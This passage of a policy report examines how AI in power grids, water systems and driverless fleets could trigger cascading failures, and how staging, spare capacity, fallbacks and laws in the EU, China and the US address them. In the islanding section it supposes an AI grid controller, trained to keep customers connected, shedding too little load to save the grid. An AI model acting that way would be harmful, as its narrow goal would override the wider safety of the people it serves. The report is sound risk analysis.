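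These trends are a good reason to expect more opportunities for an accident, but they do not show that a global catastrophe is likely. The starting probability is unknown, so it would still be unknown after doubling, and some of the new automation prevents failures.

Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts not to give a figure for harm when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and to report that as a finding. The same rule seems right for the probability of a catastrophic cascade, because the present evidence is compatible with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and with one of 1 in 10 million. Abstaining does not mean treating the probability as zero. The higher figure would justify far more spending on prevention than the lower one.

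## What stops cascades, and what do the rules require?

Some defences against cascades are worth paying for even if nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because they also prevent or shorten ordinary outages. Engineers can keep a flaw from reaching every system at once, limit how far a failure spreads, or help people restore service sooner. The EU and China have passed rules on AI in infrastructure and driverless cars, but as of December 2026 the main requirements do not yet apply.

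### Keeping one flaw from reaching everyone

A staged update goes to a few users first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. In 2024 CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw an update file that crashed about 8.5 million computers. If it had sent the file to 1% of those computers first and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed, assuming the company noticed the problem just as quickly. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages.

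Staging works less well for a forecasting model that fails only on hot evenings. If one evening in ten were hot, at random, a one-week trial would have a 52% chance of including at least one, and a 30-day trial would have a 96% chance. But hot evenings cluster in summer, so a three-month trial that starts in October could miss all of them. The vendor can run the model on data from past summers, though this won't show how it handles record heat. When an update fixes a security flaw, a longer trial also leaves most users exposed for longer.

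Buying from different suppliers gives some protection against flaws that a trial misses, but two kinds of equipment that each work alone can fail to work together. The Space Shuttle had four computers running identical programs and a fifth running a program written by another company, so that one programming error could not disable all five. At the first launch attempt, in April 1981, a timing error kept the fifth computer from synchronising with the others, so NASA postponed the flight by two days. L3Harris likewise blames an incompatibility between two types of router for the American ground stop of November 2026.

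A backup is less likely to cause such trouble if it exchanges little information with the main system. For example, a utility's control room could keep a simple program that predicts demand from the season and day of the week. It would be less accurate than a trained model, but it could run on its own and would probably make different mistakes.

### Limiting the spread

Spare capacity lets the remaining parts take over a failed part's work. Grid operators commonly follow the "N−1" rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major component. In the earlier example of four lines into a city, the weakest line, B, can carry 75 megawatts and the others at least 100. The rule would limit the city's imports to 225 megawatts, so that if one line failed, the other three would each carry 75.

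Requiring the grid to survive the loss of any two lines would lower the limit by a third, to 150 megawatts. The city would then have to build another line or generate more power itself, and either would be expensive. Trimming the trees under B so that it could also carry 100 megawatts would raise the limit to 300 megawatts for the loss of one line and 200 for the loss of two. The cheapest defence against a cascade may therefore be tree trimming, which doesn't involve AI.

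Circuit breakers stop a failure by disconnecting part of a system, and stock exchanges apply the same idea to trading. US exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. The halt gives traders time to find out whether prices are falling because of real news or a faulty program.

A badly designed circuit breaker can make a sell-off worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the fourth trading day, the market closed within half an hour of opening. Many investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators dropped the rule that evening.

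Breakers can also be too sensitive, as with the data centres that disconnected from the Virginia grid after a few brief voltage dips. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational* describes a NERC review of 26 events in Texas that involved large electronic loads. Power consumption at cryptocurrency mines fell by between 17% and 95% within milliseconds of a fault, even though the grid's protection had cleared the fault normally.

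Splitting a grid into islands can save most of it if each island quickly balances its own supply and demand. On 4 November 2006, a German operator switched off a power line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. Other lines overloaded and tripped, and the continental grid broke into three parts. The western part was about 9,000 megawatts short, so automatic systems cut off millions of households within seconds. All three parts kept running, operators rejoined them in 38 minutes, and nearly everyone had power again within two hours. But Italy could not cut demand enough when it became an island in 2003. An AI controller trained to keep customers connected might also cut off too few of them to save the rest.

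### Recovering sooner

If a cascade does bring a system down, recovery depends on equipment and skills that people seldom use. A standby generator can break without anyone noticing. If it develops a hidden fault r times a year on average, and engineers test it every T years, a fault stays hidden for about half the time between tests. As long as faults are rare, the chance that the generator is broken when somebody needs it is therefore about

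rT/2

NERC's standards require North American operators to test each power station that can restart the grid after a total blackout at least once every three calendar years. If such a station develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, the chance that it is broken when needed is about 15%. Yearly tests would reduce this to 5%, and monthly tests to 0.4%. Each test uses fuel and staff time, and some are dangerous. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl happened during a test of how the plant would power its pumps if it lost outside electricity.

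Manual operation needs practice for the same reason. A waterworks could switch off its AI controller for one morning a month and have staff run the pumps by hand. This would waste some electricity, but staff would find problems such as a seized valve or a missing key before an emergency. Staff who have safely switched off the controller every month may also be less hesitant to take over when it goes wrong.

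### Fallback design for a driverless fleet

A driverless car that loses its connection to the company's computers can stop in its lane, pull over, or continue using only its onboard sensors and software. The best choice for one car may be a poor one if a hundred cars lose their connection and all do the same thing at once.

The ambulance example from the transport failures offers a way to compare them. The ambulance has to drive along 20 of a city's 1,000 stretches of road, and a car stopped in a lane blocks the stretch it is on. Assume that 90% of cars that try to pull over find a space, and that 98% of those that continue reach a parking place without getting stuck. The company has ten recovery crews, and each takes half an hour to remove a car.

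| Fallback | Chance that one car blocks the ambulance | Chance that at least one of 100 does | Time to clear the lanes after 100 cars lose contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 2% | 88% | 5 hours |
| Pull over | 0.2% | 18% | About half an hour |
| Continue without the network | 0.04% | 4% | About half an hour |

Stopping in its lane is the worst option for a car, but a single stopped car rarely delays an ambulance, and a crew can fetch it in half an hour. If a hundred cars stop in their lanes, some roads stay blocked all afternoon.

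Pulling over also works less well when many cars do it at once, because cars in the same district compete for kerb space. If only 60 of the hundred cars find room, the chance of blocking the ambulance rises to more than half, and clearing the lanes takes two hours. Some roads have no space to pull over. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Wuhan stoppage, describes a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours while the car's emergency button and phone failed to bring help. On a road like that, a car that can still drive safely should continue to the next exit.

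Continuing has the best figures in the table, but only because the example assumes that nothing except the connection has failed. A car whose cameras have failed should stop as soon as it can. Even a working car may lack current information, such as that the police closed a street ten minutes ago. One car arriving at a police cordon is a nuisance, but a hundred could block it. If the cars have a dangerous software fault, the company cannot tell them to stop while they are out of contact.

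A sensible design would combine the options. A car with working sensors would continue for a short distance to a parking place stored in its memory, pull over if it could not get there, and stop in its lane only if it could do neither safely. The stored places would need to be spread around the city so that the cars did not all drive to the same one. Having each car wait a slightly different time before reacting would also help, since some connections would return before every car had started looking for a space. The cars would also have to stagger their requests for help once the connection returned, because simultaneous requests could create the kind of queue that formed in San Francisco. The company could test most of this by disconnecting all its cars in one district on a quiet night.

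### China's standard for automated driving

China has made part of this design mandatory. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721-2026, its first compulsory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving. A Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, while a Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, drives itself within set conditions.

Sun Hang, one of the drafters, explained the fallback rule in Tang's Xinhua report *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026). A Level 3 car that cannot continue should stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, while a Level 4 car must meet the stricter requirement of reaching a safe area clear of traffic. Ji Xuehong, an academic who studies the car industry, said in Economic Information Daily's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026) that cars should pull over and not stop in the middle of the road.

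According to ifeng, the draft sent for approval in June also required a car to control itself with its on-board systems when communication was unstable or remote assistance failed. TechNode reports that the final text includes requirements on remote assistance. If the final wording matches the draft, a Level 4 fleet would not comply if its cars were designed to stop in their lanes whenever they lost their connection to the cloud.

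SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* lists three kinds of check that manufacturers will have to pass: a review of the company's safety management, an audit of its safety file, and independent tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) adds that safety management has to cover remote software updates and risks from suppliers. This could catch a flaw before it reaches a whole fleet.

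The checks may not show how a hundred cars behave together, because they mainly concern a company and a type of vehicle. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the spring draft, found that most of the draft was qualitative and used undefined words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient". The draft's requirements for Level 4 were much shorter than those for Level 3, although Level 4 cars have no driver to fall back on.

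Shanghai's local rules deal more directly with a stranded fleet. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, says that operators of driverless test and demonstration vehicles there must send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes and have one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three with official approval. Even with that approval, a company with 100 such cars would need at least 34 remote officers on duty. If all the cars stopped at once, ten recovery crews would be far too few to reach them within 15 minutes.

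China's national safety standard for driverless cars takes effect on 1 July 2027. China allowed robotaxis back on the roads in July 2026 (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*), so they can operate for almost a year before the standard applies. The United States had no comparable national standard when Sidley compared the two countries in April 2026.

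### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as "high-risk" when it is used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records, design for human oversight and make the systems robust, for example with backup plans. The Act does not limit how many operators may depend on the same system.

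These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for AI in critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. An infrastructure system that is on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those at some municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

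The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception matters for systems that could start a cascade. The invented water controller exists to run pumps efficiently, but its failure leaves people without water, so it probably counts. A load forecaster that advises a dispatcher is harder to classify, because a bad forecast is dangerous only if the reserves and the dispatcher fail too. The vendor could reasonably argue that the forecaster itself endangers nobody.

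Driverless cars are mostly outside these duties. The Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, which the Commission is supposed to update with the Act's requirements in mind. The Omnibus moved machinery to a similar arrangement, so fewer of the Act's duties apply directly to factory robots.

### US guidance and rules for data centres

The United States has mostly voluntary guidance on AI in infrastructure. In December 2025 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partner agencies in several countries published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and breakers. The agencies advise operators to learn how AI can fail, use it only where the benefits justify the risk, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, a paper by Sledjeski from the research organisation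 MITRE, offers best practices for use "should Congress decide to regulate" such AI. Older binding rules, such as NERC's three-year testing requirement, still apply whatever software a utility uses, including AI that schedules power stations.

Rules for large computing loads are further along. The federal energy regulator, FERC, issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) on 16 July, giving NERC until 31 December to propose its first mandatory standards for these loads. FERC also told NERC to file a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC had already promised to act by the end of the year, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable provides. The largest of the Virginia disconnections came six days after the order.

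A data centre's owner would have to register with NERC before the standards could bind it. Compute Law Blog's *NERC grid reliability rules for large AI data centers* gives the proposed thresholds: a total connected load of at least 20 megawatts, a connection at 60 kilovolts or more, and at least 1 megawatt of computing. Seventy-five sites of 20 megawatts would match the 1,500 megawatts that disconnected from the grid in 2024, so the proposal would cover sites that matter mainly when many disconnect together. According to National Law Review, this may be the first time FERC has considered placing reliability duties directly on a group of electricity consumers.

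The standards are not final, but Texas offers an example. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* describes rules from the state's grid operator, ERCOT, that define which voltage and frequency disturbances a large computing site should stay connected through. The rules also cover the return to normal consumption, because thousands of megawatts coming back at once could cause a second disturbance. Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) notes that ERCOT requires detailed models of the sites so it can check whether they would comply.

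Until NERC's standards take effect, most of its advice to data centres is optional. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026) describes a June guideline that addresses developers and equipment makers as well as utilities, but that none of them has to follow. The proposed standards concern electricity use, so they would apply both to sites that train AI and to sites that only store files. They would make data centres less likely to spread a failure but would not regulate what the software inside them does.

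### Do frontier-AI laws apply to narrow systems?

Laws on the most advanced AI mostly exclude narrow systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a foundation model as one designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

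A load forecaster would meet neither part of the definition. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per model parameter for each piece of training data. A forecaster with a million parameters and 10 million pieces of data would need about 6 × 10^13 operations, less than a trillionth of the threshold. Even a driving system trained with 10^26 operations would probably not qualify, because it is built for one task.

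SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk by the kind of event. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, far below any of the thresholds for a global catastrophe. But it must also result from help with weapons of mass destruction, from a model that escapes control, or from a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A forecast that accidentally caused a statewide blackout would not qualify, even if a frontier model produced it.

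The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This rule also does not cover a narrow model, however many utilities use it.

| Rule | Main threshold | Does it cover a utility's load forecaster? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in infrastructure | Use as a safety component | Possibly | Duties start 2 December 2027 |
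| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 operations | No | Applies |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Applies |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Level 3 or 4 vehicle | No | Starts 1 July 2027 |
| NERC's proposed registration | 20 MW, 60 kV and 1 MW of computing | No, though it could cover the data centre that runs it | Filing due 31 December 2026 |

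### Would strict rules delay safer infrastructure?

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky think the gaps need attention soon. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Load-Bearing* (3 December 2026), argues that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to safeguard it. AI is becoming essential to power, transport and communications, which it needs in order to run. The researchers also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They compare AI adoption with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with.

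Their main recommendation is to apply established methods for managing new technology in critical systems, and to do so now. They argue that the current surge of investment can cover the cost of making AI more resilient, while later changes could be impractical or far too expensive. In an earlier article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky called for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI depends on, so that one component's failure does not cause a wider outage.

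The argument about timing is convincing where AI replaces something physical. A waterworks can keep its manual valves by paying to maintain them, but reinstalling them after ten years would mean digging up pipes and training a new crew. The argument is weaker for software that an operator can easily replace, where a year or two of experience might lead to better rules.

The usual objection to strict rules is that they delay AI that would make infrastructure safer. AI can dampen cascades as well as cause them, so delaying it can also do harm. Deloitte's *AI for Infrastructure Resilience* says that predictive maintenance and early warnings can shorten recovery times, though Deloitte is a consultancy that advises on such projects. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, warns that attackers are already using AI against industrial controllers.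 Its 18 recommendations include helping operators use AI in their defences. A long approval process could leave the attackers with better tools than the utilities.

Delaying a program for a safety review is worthwhile if the expected losses it prevents exceed the savings given up during the delay. Suppose a new control program would save $50 million a year by preventing small outages, and a review holds it back for a year. If there is a 1% chance that the program contains a shared flaw that would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, so the review is worthwhile if it has at least a 50% chance of catching the flaw. If the chance of a flaw is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $10 million, and the review costs more than it can save. Nobody has good figures for such flaws, so supporters and opponents of a review can each choose a number that supports their view.

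There is little evidence on real rules, and it concerns business costs more than safety. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* cites a Commission estimate that a wider package of simplified digital rules could save companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That estimate does not show that the old rules kept any useful safety system off the market. In China, SESEC expects the driving standard to raise the cost of entry for poorly prepared companies. But Gu Jianmin, an executive at the parts supplier Valeo, told Xiao and Ge that the standard removes barriers to legal operation and will probably speed up deployment. Valeo may benefit from faster deployment, but manufacturers do often prefer a known requirement to an unpredictable one.

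The EU's treatment of existing systems could cause the kind of delay that critics fear. A utility with an exempt forecasting system might keep using it after 2027, because a safer replacement would have to meet the new requirements. Rules about the surrounding equipment cause less delay. A waterworks that has to keep manual valves and practise using them can still install a better controller right away, without getting the new model approved.
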